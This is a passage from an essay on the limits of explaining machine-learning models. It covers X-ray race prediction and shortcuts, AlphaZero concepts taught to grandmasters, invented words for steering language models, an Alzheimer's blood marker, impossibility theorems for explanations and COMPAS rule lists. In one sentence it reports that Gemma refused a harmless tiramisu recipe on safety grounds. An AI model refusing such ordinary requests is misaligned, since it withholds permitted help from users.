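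That is more than their evidence supports. The system describes images in the vocabulary of radiology, so it is likely to miss a pattern that radiologists have no words for. On a test with known answers, its top description was right only 47% of the time. Nobody tested whether removing the devices made the predictions worse. Almost any ninth of an X-ray also contains most of the signal, but the tip of a catheter is in only one place. Views, grey levels and devices are plausible parts of the explanation, but no one has shown that together they account for an AUC of 0.97.

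### Why an unseen pattern may be a shortcut

An unseen pattern could be a sign of disease that medicine has overlooked, or it could be a shortcut. *AI pitfalls and what not to do* describes models for COVID-19 and pneumonia that learned to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. Suppose 40 of 100 X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia, and 5 of 100 from another. A model that recognised only the hospital would have an AUC of 0.75 without using any information about the lungs.

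If developers test this model on new patients from the same two hospitals, it will do just as well. A radiologist who knew that it relied on the hospital's label in the corner would object at once, but they couldn't object to a pattern they couldn't see. Testing at a third hospital would expose this shortcut, but not one based on a practice that all three hospitals share, such as using portable machines for the sickest patients. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities*, which covers 112,104 X-rays, found several common abnormalities more often in front-to-back images, even after adjusting for age and sex. Because race prediction works across hospitals, local quirks can't explain it, but widespread practices still could.

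A diagnostic model could use race as a shortcut in the same way, because recorded rates of disease differ between racial groups. Gichoya and colleagues write that models "appear to make use of this capability", but their own experiments tested only whether networks can predict race.

To test whether a diagnostic model encodes race, Sutariya and Petersen trained a network to detect disease, froze it, and trained a small add-on to predict race from its internal numbers. The add-on's AUC was 0.64 on patients from the same hospital and 0.62 on patients from another, far below the scores of networks trained to predict race. They had already taken some precautions, such as leaving out side views. Cropping the images to a box around the lungs lowered the race AUC at the second hospital to 0.59 and barely affected diagnosis. Blacking out everything beyond the lungs and a margin around them lowered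 it to 0.57, but the diagnosis AUC also fell, from 0.74 to 0.70. At the original hospital, neither method changed either AUC much.

A model can contain information about race without using it. Ben Glocker and colleagues, whose work Sutariya and Petersen summarise, found about as much racial information in models for diagnosing disease as in a network trained on everyday photographs, so learning to diagnose had added little or nothing. Differences between racial groups were larger in a "foundation model", a general-purpose network that developers adapt to many tasks. *AI Chest X-ray Model Analysis Reveals Race and Sex Bias* (2023), a press release on that work from the radiologists' society RSNA, reports significant differences between Asian and Black patients in the features the model used to detect disease.

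Other evidence suggests that diagnostic models may use race as a shortcut. Trafton's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* describes a 2024 study in which Yuzhe Yang and others found that the models whose internal features best predicted race, sex and age also had the largest gaps in diagnostic accuracy between groups. This is a correlation across models, so something else about the models could have caused both. Diagnostic models probably vary in whether they use race, and how much.

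### Correcting the errors without explaining the pattern

Unequal errors can harm patients whatever causes them. Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, found that models labelled ill patients as healthy more often if they were Black, Hispanic, female, young or insured through Medicaid, the American programme for people on low incomes. Glocker and colleagues found that such gaps tend to disappear after adjusting for age, sex and the mix of diseases, which helps to explain them.

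Some gaps come from the threshold, the score above which a model reports disease. Suppose two healthy patients in group A score 0.3 and 0.5, and two ill ones score 0.6 and 0.8. In group B every score is 0.2 lower. Within each group, the model scores every ill patient above every healthy one, so the AUC is 1. But with a shared threshold of 0.45, the model raises a false alarm in group A and misses an ill patient in group B. Thresholds of 0.55 for A and 0.35 for B would remove both errors without anyone needing to know why the scores differ.

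Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, found signs of this in 117 chest X-ray models tested at two hospitals. No model's AUC differed significantly between racial groups at either hospital. But false alarm rates differed significantly in 107 models at one hospital, typically by 12 per 100 X-rays without the disease, and in 54 models at the other, typically by 6. Groups with fewer false alarms tended to have more missed cases. Among patients under 40 at the first hospital, the typical model gave false alarms for 13 of 100 healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from White patients. But it detected disease in 50 of 100 diseased X-rays from Hispanic patients, compared with 70 of 100 from White patients.

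The groups were small, so the study could have missed moderate differences in AUC. Still, the gap in false alarms was about the same when Lotfinia and colleagues trained the underlying network on racially balanced data, and even when they didn't train it at all and fitted only the final step. They suggest checking the thresholds before retraining a model, though they didn't test new thresholds.

Lotter chose a separate threshold for each X-ray view, which reduced the racial gap in missed diagnoses. Separate thresholds probably can't close the gap completely, since Lotfinia and colleagues found significant differences in false alarms in 102 of the 117 models even when they compared patients with the same view.

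Setting thresholds by race would be more direct, but Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues raise several objections. People don't always describe their race in the same way, and some groups are too small to give a reliable threshold. The number of thresholds grows quickly if hospitals also want to allow for sex, age and insurance. In some cases the only way to equalise both kinds of error is to deliberately make the model worse for one group.

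Yang and colleagues instead retrained their models, either by rewarding good results for the worst-served group or by forcing the models to discard information about race and sex. Both methods worked for patients from the original hospital. On data from five other sources, overall accuracy stayed high, but large gaps between groups reappeared in some cases. The researchers advise hospitals to test any model on their own patients before using it.

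## Chess ideas taught to grandmasters

The researchers who studied retinas and X-rays mostly changed an image and recorded what happened to the network's output. Other researchers start with the numbers a network computes on the way to its output. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this with AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind. They looked for ideas that human players lacked and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. The journal version is *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

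AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games, and it plays better than any human. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure plays out possible continuations. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, showed that many familiar human chess concepts are present in the network's internal numbers. Schut and colleagues wanted to find concepts in AlphaZero that were unfamiliar to humans.

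### A concept as a direction

For every position, each layer of the network produces a list of numbers, 16,384 of them in the layers that Schut and colleagues searched. The team represents a concept as a list of weights, one for each number. A position's score for the concept is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching weight. The weights are a direction in a space of 16,384 dimensions, and positions with higher scores lie further along it.

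To find the weights, the team took two continuations from AlphaZero's search, the line it chose and a worse one it rejected. If the chosen line follows some idea, positions along it should score higher for that idea than positions on the rejected line. So the team looked for the weights v that

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t,

where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's numbers after t moves of the chosen and rejected lines. ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring plus and minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most weights to zero, so that irrelevant numbers drop out.

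Suppose a layer had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 3, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give scores of 5 and 3, which meets the condition. The weights (1, 1, 0) also meet it, with scores of 7 and 5, but the extra weight is unnecessary. Many sets of weights can satisfy a single comparison, so the team added more rejected lines that branched off at later moves. For plans that work by preventing something, they reversed the inequality.

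### Filtering for ideas that are useful and new

Most directions found this way are either familiar or useless. To improve the odds of finding one that is new and useful, the team began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. (A player with that advantage can expect to score about 61% of the points.) AlphaZero must have learned late in training whatever separates the two versions, so the difference is unlikely to be basic.

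They chose which layers to search by comparing AlphaZero's games with grandmasters' games. In one late layer, positions from AlphaZero's games spread over 8,269 independent directions and those from human games over 7,857, a difference of about 5%. In another layer, the difference was about 3%. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a different chess network. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in its deeper layers.

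The team then tested whether another network could learn each concept. They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the later version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions, with the later version's moves as the answers, and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games instead helped it less. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

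Finally, the team tried to rebuild each concept's weights, first using directions from AlphaZero's games and then using directions from human games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the closer match regardless of how many directions were used. That removed another 27.1%, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates survived both stages. Because the novelty filter compares two samples of games, it can show that an idea is poorly represented in grandmaster play, but some players might still know it.

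For puzzles, the team picked positions where AlphaZero's chosen line scored higher on the concept than a worse line at every step. The correct answer was AlphaZero's line.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

The four grandmasters were current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts, and nobody told them what the concepts were. They first tried four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. The team randomly assigned the puzzles to the first or last round.

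| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, two falls and a net gain of 11 puzzles, the usual formula gives at least about 0.3, which puts the gain fewer than three standard errors above zero. A cruder test counts only the direction of each change, and if rises and falls were equally likely, ten changes would split at least as unevenly as eight to two about 11% of the time. The players probably improved, but the evidence is much weaker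 than it would be if the published standard error were right.

Even if the improvement were certain, it wouldn't show that the grandmasters had learned these particular concepts, because no control group studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles. After a dozen surprising solutions, a player might just start looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, and answer that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. But their own test on networks gives some reason to worry, because a network trained on one concept's puzzles also got better at random positions. They call the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

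One player went from solving none of four puzzles on a concept to solving two of four. In one puzzle for that concept, the player put a bishop on its natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, provoking a pawn move that weakened the shelter of Black's king, and then retreated it to the natural square. The pawn move made it possible for White to give up the queen, worth 9 points on the usual scale, for a knight and a bishop, together worth 6. Without it, White would have a losing position. In another puzzle for the same concept, White sacrifices a pawn near its own king to gain space.

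A good player can follow either solution once it is on the board, but Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two have in common. Their best description is that the plans exploit the opponent's weaknesses and often improve the placement of White's pieces, which would fit much of ordinary chess. The grandmasters had only examples, without a written list of differences like the one the ophthalmologists had when they learned to sort retinas, and may have picked up a skill that nobody can describe.

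### Inventing words for machine concepts

Been Kim, one of the chess researchers, thinks part of the problem is vocabulary. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines divide the world differently, so the nearest human word for a machine concept can mislead. For example, OpenAI researchers found a unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and it became known as the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded people that the unit might differ from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody had checked.

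Hewitt and colleagues accept that a long description in existing words may be possible, but they compare relying on one to living without the word "house". People would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and couldn't form words like "courthouse".

A language model represents each word, or piece of a word, as a list of numbers. The researchers add an invented word with its own list and adjust only that list during training. Each training example has a request containing the new word, an answer to favour and an answer to avoid. The word comes to mean whatever distinguishes the favoured answers from the others.

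Two of the three experiments used the method to convey a human concept to Gemma, a small Google model. One new word made Gemma much better at writing answers of a requested length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, which it had never managed on the test questions. Another made its answers more varied. When asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, the original model chose 5 and 7 so often that 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including the right number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. Adding the new word to the request raised the model's chance sharply.

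The third experiment went in the other direction. Gemma scored its own answers out of five, and the team trained a word for whatever distinguished the high-scoring answers from the low-scoring ones. Requests for answers with "extremely" much of this quality produced an average score of 3.8, modestly higher than the 3.2 for "extremely not". Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. Asked for the opposite, it refused on safety grounds. After reading the answers, the researchers could say in ordinary English that refusals were often among the lowest-scoring.

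### Steering without understanding

The main objection is that people can use a word to control a model without learning what the word means. Hewitt and colleagues concede that referring to a concept isn't the same as understanding it, and a follow-up shows how large the difference can be. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven kinds of answer, including short answers, flattering answers and wrong answers. On average, using the words closed 92% of the gap between Gemma's usual answers and the training examples. The team then asked Gemma what the words meant and tested each reply by putting it into the request in place of the new word.

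Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced single-sentence answers. "Give me a lack answer" is nearly meaningless to a person, but it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median answer from Gemini, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

Longer descriptions, which Gemini compiled from Gemma's replies to a questionnaire, closed 83% of the gap on average. But the test only checks whether a description produces the behaviour. The description of the word for wrong answers included instructions to produce random characters, misspellings and incomplete sentences. It closed 127% of the gap, compared with 103% for the word itself, but it would give a reader a poor idea of what the team had trained the word to do.

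*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) describes an invented "and" that combines instructions. Other invented words in the study made a model answer in a given language. These ended up fairly close to the language's ordinary name, with a similarity of 0.44 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For the invented "and", the nearest existing word scored about 0.1, which is almost random. The researchers know what the invented "and" does because they trained it, but they couldn't have worked that out from the words nearest to it.

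If a bank had a word like this for a pattern in its loan model, its developers could reduce the pattern's influence and see which applicants' results changed, which would help them look for shortcuts in the model. But a refused applicant would learn only that the refusal involved a pattern whose name they had never heard.

### A possible blood marker for Alzheimer's disease

Scientists can sometimes turn what they find inside a model into a claim they can test without it. Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of neural networks, gives an example in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The company examined Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA and on methylation, a chemical mark that helps control genes. Prima Mente had used Pleiades to detect Alzheimer's disease from loose fragments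 of DNA in blood, with training data from 81 people, about half of whom had the diagnosis.

Goodfire used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, only a few of which are active at once. Nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect Alzheimer's, and all nine correlated strongly with the length of the DNA fragments. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease.

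They then built an interpretable model from fragment lengths alone. Seven measures of length in each of 354 regions of the genome gave 2,478 candidate features. The team kept the 11 that their selection procedure chose in at least 90 of 100 random resamplings of the training data, and combined them in a formula with fixed weights. On 25 people from a separate study, the formula had an AUC of 0.78. Similar formulas based on methylation and on the types of cell the DNA came from had AUCs of 0.55 and 0.54, and a combination of all three had an AUC of 0.84. On people with Parkinson's disease, the combined formula did no better than chance (0.51), so it probably isn't detecting brain disease in general.

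With only 25 people, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, so the ranking of the two could easily change in a larger study. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, much as an X-ray network may rely on the machine's settings. Goodfire had begun testing larger groups.

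Other laboratories can measure fragment lengths without using Pleiades. The formula could work or fail on new patients whether or not Goodfire has read the network correctly. This pattern was much easier to extract than the chess concepts because biologists already had a name for fragment length and a way to measure it.

### Why chess is easier than medicine or law

Schut and colleagues chose chess partly because they could check the value of an idea more easily than in science or medicine. Every game ends in a win, a loss or a draw, and a grandmaster who doubts a move can play out the position as often as they like. AlphaZero's strength is also well established, so it is reasonable to mark players against its moves. Its training games came from the rules of chess, so the data had none of the misleading traces that hospital equipment or blood sampling can leave.

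A doctor checking the Alzheimer's marker has to find new patients, may wait years for some diagnoses to become certain, and can't rerun a patient's life with a different treatment. In law, people may disagree about which outcome was right even when they know all the facts. Courts also owe people reasons for their decisions, whereas a chess player can win with a move they can't explain.

The team recruited only top grandmasters because they suspected that a person must already be at the edge of human knowledge to learn ideas beyond it. Most patients and defendants have no comparable expertise in the decisions made about them.

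## Proofs about the limits of explanation

The chess researchers couldn't say what their puzzles had in common, but this doesn't show that no explanation exists, because someone else might still find one. A proof could show that none exists, and several researchers have tried to supply one.

### Why a shorter explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, treats a model as a function f that turns each input into an output. An explanation is a second function, g, that approximates f and is simple enough for people to follow. Rao measures a function's simplicity by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A program that approves every loan is very short, but one that reproduces 20,000 unrelated yes-or-no decisions needs about 20,000 bits just to store the answers.

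The main theorem is that if

K(g) < K(f) − c,

where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then g and f give different outputs for at least one input. To see why, suppose they agreed on every input. The program for g would then also compute f, so f would have a program shorter than its own shortest program, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, but its result follows mostly from the definitions, and it would apply equally to things other than AI models, such as a summary of the tax code. It also doesn't show how often the explanation is wrong, or by how much. Rao adds a lower bound on the worst-case error, which is the largest gap between f and g on any input. This error must be at least as large as the smallest possible difference between two outputs. For a model that answers only yes or no, the bound guarantees only that the explanation is wrong on at least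 one input. For a model that outputs a score on a continuous scale, two scores can be arbitrarily close, so the bound is zero.

Rao argues that the average error must be above zero too, but there are exceptions. Suppose a credit model follows one simple rule for every application it could receive, and behaves chaotically only on impossible ones, such as an application from someone aged minus 40. An explanation that states the simple rule differs from the model on some impossible applications, but its average error on real ones is zero.

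Larger errors are almost certain if the function is random. Suppose a function has 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a coin toss decides the output for each of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. Almost certainly, every rule shorter than about 189,000 bits will get at least a quarter of the combinations wrong. (Rao states the result for rules nearly as long as the full table of outputs, but the proof only works up to about 18% of that length.) But nobody could train a useful model on such a function, because the outputs in the training data would not help predict the others. A model that predicts new cases well must have found some regularity.

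Rao also considers functions whose output can change only at a limited rate. One way to describe such a function is to divide each input's range into intervals and list one output for every combination. With ten intervals, two inputs need 100 entries and 30 inputs need 10³⁰. This shows only that a table of that size is enough, and a shorter description might exist. Rao also claims a lower limit on the description's length for every function of this kind, but a function that always gives the same output is a counterexample. Real data tend to vary in fewer ways than the number of inputs suggests. If 1,000 inputs vary in only about ten independent ways, the size of the table grows with the tenth power of the number of intervals, not the thousandth.

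### What the theorems mean for regulation

Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand, and negligible explanation error. The argument assumes that people can handle only a fixed amount of complexity, that some models exceed it, and that for complex enough models the minimum error is too large to neglect. The last assumption is weak because Rao's bound on this error doesn't grow with the complexity of the model, but stays at one wrong answer for yes-or-no outputs and at zero for continuous scores.

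The result therefore holds if regulators insist on a short explanation that reproduces every output exactly. Rao suggests that Article 13 of the EU's AI Act may be contradictory for complex models, because it requires "sufficient transparency" and lets users "interpret the system's output" while the system stays accurate. But neither phrase demands a short program that matches the model on every input. Rao advises regulators to specify, for each purpose, which inputs an explanation has to cover, how much error they will tolerate and what form the explanation may take.

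Suzuki proves a stronger theorem that also covers explanations of single outputs. It defines an explanation as completely faithful if someone could use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any precision. Leaving out some small terms,

surprise + length of explanation ≥ complexity of the correct output,

with each quantity averaged over cases and measured in bits. Surprise is low when the model gives the correct output a high probability. Suppose the correct answers to a set of questions take 3,000 bits each to specify, even for someone who has the question. If a model's average surprise is 1,000 bits, a completely faithful explanation must average roughly 2,000 bits or more.

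For a yes-or-no decision, though, the right-hand side is only a small constant, because a program that prints "yes" is tiny, so the theorem sets no useful minimum length. By Suzuki's definition, telling a loan applicant the exact probability that the model assigned to default is a completely faithful explanation, although it explains nothing. The theorem is more restrictive for systems that write text or draw pictures. It could also apply to a credit model if the network's internal numbers counted as part of the output, but few applicants want those explained. Suzuki doesn't set limits on partly faithful explanations, and recommends explaining the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

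### Twenty yes-or-no inputs

Suppose a model takes 20 yes-or-no inputs and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. Mathematicians call this the parity function. If each input is an independent coin toss, someone who has read 19 of them can still only guess the output, because it depends on the last one. Any rule that uses fewer than 20 inputs is right half the time.

A decision tree, which asks about one input at a time, is a standard example of an interpretable model. It would need 1,048,576 end points to compute this function exactly. A tree with 10,000 end points would be right at most 50.5% of the time. An end point does better than a coin toss only if the tree has asked about all 20 inputs, and it then covers just one combination of them. *The Role of Depth, Width, and Tree Size in Expressiveness* (2024) proves a similar result for a broader family of functions.

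Yet one sentence was enough to describe the model completely. A program for it takes a line or two, so Rao's theorem doesn't rule out explaining it. Each question in the tree can be about only one input. *Fourier Growth of Parity Decision Trees* (2021) studies trees in which a single question can be whether the number of yeses in any chosen group of inputs is odd, and a tree of that kind needs only one question to represent this model.

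Whether a pattern is incomprehensible therefore depends on the language allowed for explaining it. *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations* (Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) gives a geometrical example, which in two dimensions amounts to describing a circle on a map with a decision tree. A tree that can test only how far north a point lies can't approximate the circle, because points inside and outside it can be equally far north. A tree that can test which side of any straight line a point is on can come as close as anyone wants, although it may need more and more lines when the points crowd around the edge. If there is a gap between the points inside and those outside, a fixed number of lines is enough.

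The same thing happens with ordinary financial data. A loan officer can check whether someone's debts exceed 40% of their income. A decision tree that tests debt and income only separately has to approximate that one check with a long series of smaller ones.

Switching from one programming language to another changes Kolmogorov complexity by at most a constant, so Rao considers the choice of language a minor matter. That is reasonable for very long programs, but the constant may be decisive for a person who can take in perhaps a paragraph, because it includes the definitions of any concepts they lack. "Odd" is a short explanation only for people who already know what it means. A new word also can't shorten every explanation. The made-up pattern of 1,000 weak clues would still need a very long list unless someone found a common cause.

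### What feature attributions cannot reveal

Changing any one of the 20 inputs to the parity function reverses its answer. SHAP gives each input an equal 5% share of the output, so a reader might conclude that no single input matters much.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this kind of problem is widespread. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

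- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a set of comparison cases.
- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, an input's score depends only on its own function.

SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties. The theorem also requires some comparison cases to lie outside the range of values the user is asking about. The type of model must be flexible enough to combine any behaviour within that range with different behaviour elsewhere, as neural networks usually are.

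Under these conditions, a user can't reliably tell from the attribution scores alone whether raising an input would raise or lower the output, or even whether the output depends on that input at all. Suppose a model's only input is income, its average approval score is 0.5, and it gives an applicant earning £30,000 a score of 0.6. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at +0.1. The attribution is the same whether the approval score rises or falls with income around £30,000, as long as the scores of people on very different incomes keep the average at 0.5.

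The theorem is about the worst case, so a method it applies to could still work well on most real models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed the inputs to see how the networks behaved, and compared the results with the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all tests. Simpler methods that use only small changes around a case did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

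There are important exceptions. Attributions correctly describe the behaviour of a linear model (a weighted sum of its inputs). The gradient (the slope of the output at the current input) correctly describes the effect of a tiny change in an input, even for a complicated model.

Developers can also change the inputs and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model depends on any of ten inputs. The test would catch at least 90% of cases in which changing the inputs by up to 5% moved the output by more than 1%, and would raise no false alarms, provided that the output can't change too abruptly. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs tested together. By the same formula, a single input would need about five runs, so a bank can easily test whether its model uses one suspicious input.

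Bhattacharjee (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, considers outside auditors who can see only a model's decisions and the explanations that come with them. If the model takes many inputs, these auditors may need an enormous number of queries to establish that the explanations aren't made up.

### The time needed to find the shortest reason

Even if a short, exact explanation exists, a computer may take too long to find it. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) studies "sufficient reasons", sets of input values that guarantee the output whatever the other inputs are. One example is an imagined journal whose software rejects a paper because it has more than ten pages and uses a font smaller than 11 points, regardless of what else is in it.

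For a linear model, a computer can quickly find the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the inputs according to how much they contribute. For a neural network, it may have to search through sets of inputs and, for each set, check every combination of values for the remaining inputs. Thirty yes-or-no inputs form about a billion sets, and checking a single set of five can require testing more than 33 million combinations of the other 25.

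Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete for neural networks. Under standard assumptions, this means that no method can always solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. It would remain hard even for a machine that could instantly solve NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a fast general method.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people generally consider readable. But anyone can read a sufficient reason off the path a tree takes to its answer, though it may not be the shortest. An applicant loses little if a correct reason includes one unnecessary item. The NP-completeness result is also about the worst case, as Barceló and colleagues acknowledge, and the problem may be much easier for particular networks.

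### Do the proofs make explanation unattainable?

An explanation that is wrong for some inputs may still be good enough. Suppose a credit model with 20 yes-or-no inputs refuses everyone with a missed payment and approves everyone else, except that 100 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of inputs get the opposite answer for no discernible reason. A complete description has to include those exceptions. The missed-payment rule alone is wrong for about 0.01% of combinations, which is harmless if no real applicant has any of them.

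But a few combinations can cover many people, since some profiles are far more common than others. Rare errors can also be the ones that matter most. Rao considers worst-case error the relevant measure for safety-critical systems because they may need a guarantee for every possible input. A summary of a drug pump's software could be right for 99.99% of sensor readings but omit the combination that causes a fatal dose. Similarly, an applicant who falls under one of the 100 exceptions gets a false reason, even if everyone else gets a true one.

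The lender can avoid some of these errors by running the one-line rule alongside the model and withholding the rule as an explanation whenever their results differ. That protects the applicant from a reason that contradicts the decision, but it doesn't help the designer of the drug pump, who needs to find the dangerous combination before it occurs.

Another way around Rao's theorem is to explain one decision at a time. If a model refuses everyone with three missed payments, those missed payments are an exact reason for refusing a particular applicant, however complicated the rest of the model is. Such a short reason doesn't always exist. For the parity function, only the full set of 20 inputs guarantees the output.

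Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, test how much explanations of single decisions reveal about models that use tables of data. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some way the model might treat other cases that the decision alone didn't rule out. Gradients, SHAP scores and ordinary counterfactuals all fail this test when the user knows almost nothing about how complex the model is. They pass for suitably simple models. For example, SHAP scores become informative if the user knows that the model is a decision tree with a limited number of levels.

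The refused applicant's counterfactual was an income of £45,000. If the model could be arbitrarily complicated, it might still refuse them at £46,000. If the bank also guarantees that raising their income to £45,000 was the smallest change that would have worked, the applicant learns that smaller changes would have failed, but not whether £46,000 would have worked. If the bank guaranteed that extra income never counts against anyone, the applicant would know that £46,000 would have worked too.

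Günther and colleagues prove that exact nearest counterfactuals and rules without exceptions remain informative even for very complicated models. But Barceló and colleagues found that these explanations are hard to compute for neural networks. Finding the smallest change that reverses a network's output is NP-complete, and even checking that a proposed rule has no exceptions is about as hard.

Günther and colleagues set a strict standard: to count as informative, an explanation has to rule something out with certainty. They leave open whether many explanations together could make a conclusion probable, and accept that uninformative explanations can still help developers look for bugs. A refused applicant has more reason than a developer to want certainty, and the bank can provide some by choosing a model whose behaviour it can guarantee.

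Rao's theorem also leaves open whether choosing such a model would reduce accuracy, because it compares an explanation with a particular model, not with the outcomes the model predicts. Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting numbers can be equally accurate but disagree about some applicants. Part of each network's complexity may be left over from its starting numbers and contribute nothing to its predictions. A much simpler model would have to differ from both networks on some inputs, but it could be right just as often.

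## Re-arrest and pneumonia scores: when a simple model is as accurate

Many high-stakes decisions rely on data in tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or number of previous arrests. Researchers have trained interpretable models and black boxes on the same hundreds of tables, so they can measure how much predictive performance is lost by using an interpretable model instead of the best black box.

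### Three rules against a commercial score

In parts of the United States, judges deciding on bail or parole see a score from COMPAS, a commercial product that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The company computes the score from more than 130 factors and keeps the formula secret. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares it with a model that fits in four lines:

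1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On records from Broward County, Florida, COMPAS and a simple model have similar rates of false alarms and missed cases, so they are about equally accurate. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) gives percentages for 7,214 defendants from the same county. COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, and a formula with two inputs, age and number of previous convictions, was right about 67% of the time. Police arrested about 45% of the defendants again within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everyone would have been right about 55% of the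 time.

COMPAS may be simple enough for people to follow, so this comparison alone doesn't refute the claim that complex models find patterns people can't. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin infers from its documentation that people could follow the formula if the company published it. Dressel and Farid also trained a support vector machine, a flexible kind of black box, which is a more telling comparison. It used seven inputs and was right only 65% of the time. Rudin also cites studies that found little difference between readable and standard machine-learning models for many types of crime and several definitions of reoffending.

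A short list of inputs is easier to check. If clerks mistyped 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% of forms with three entries. A judge can also see more easily what a short list leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

Secrecy also forces outsiders to guess which factors a model uses. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple formula to account for COMPAS scores. The formula relied on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can approximate a score that doesn't. Anyone can read the rule list and see that it uses sex but not race, and can argue about whether it should use sex.

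Still, all these models are wrong about roughly a third of defendants, so a readable model can be as accurate as a black box and yet too inaccurate to decide whether someone goes to jail.

### Why so many models tie

Many different models can be about equally accurate, as networks trained from different starting numbers often are. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) defines the Rashomon set as all the models of a given type that perform almost as well as the best one on the training data. In symbols, it contains every model f for which

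L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the error and θ is a small tolerance, such as one percentage point.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise, or chance in the outcome itself. Whether someone is re-arrested within two years depends partly on events that aren't on record at release, such as whether they find a job. When outcomes are this uncertain, missing a pattern reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose a tenth of defendants share a combination of facts that raises their risk to 52%. A complex model that uses this combination predicts an arrest and is right for 52% of them, while a simple model that omits it predicts no arrest and is right for 48%. The complex model is four points more accurate on a tenth of the defendants, or 0.4 of a point overall. If the same combination made an arrest certain, the overall difference would be ten points.

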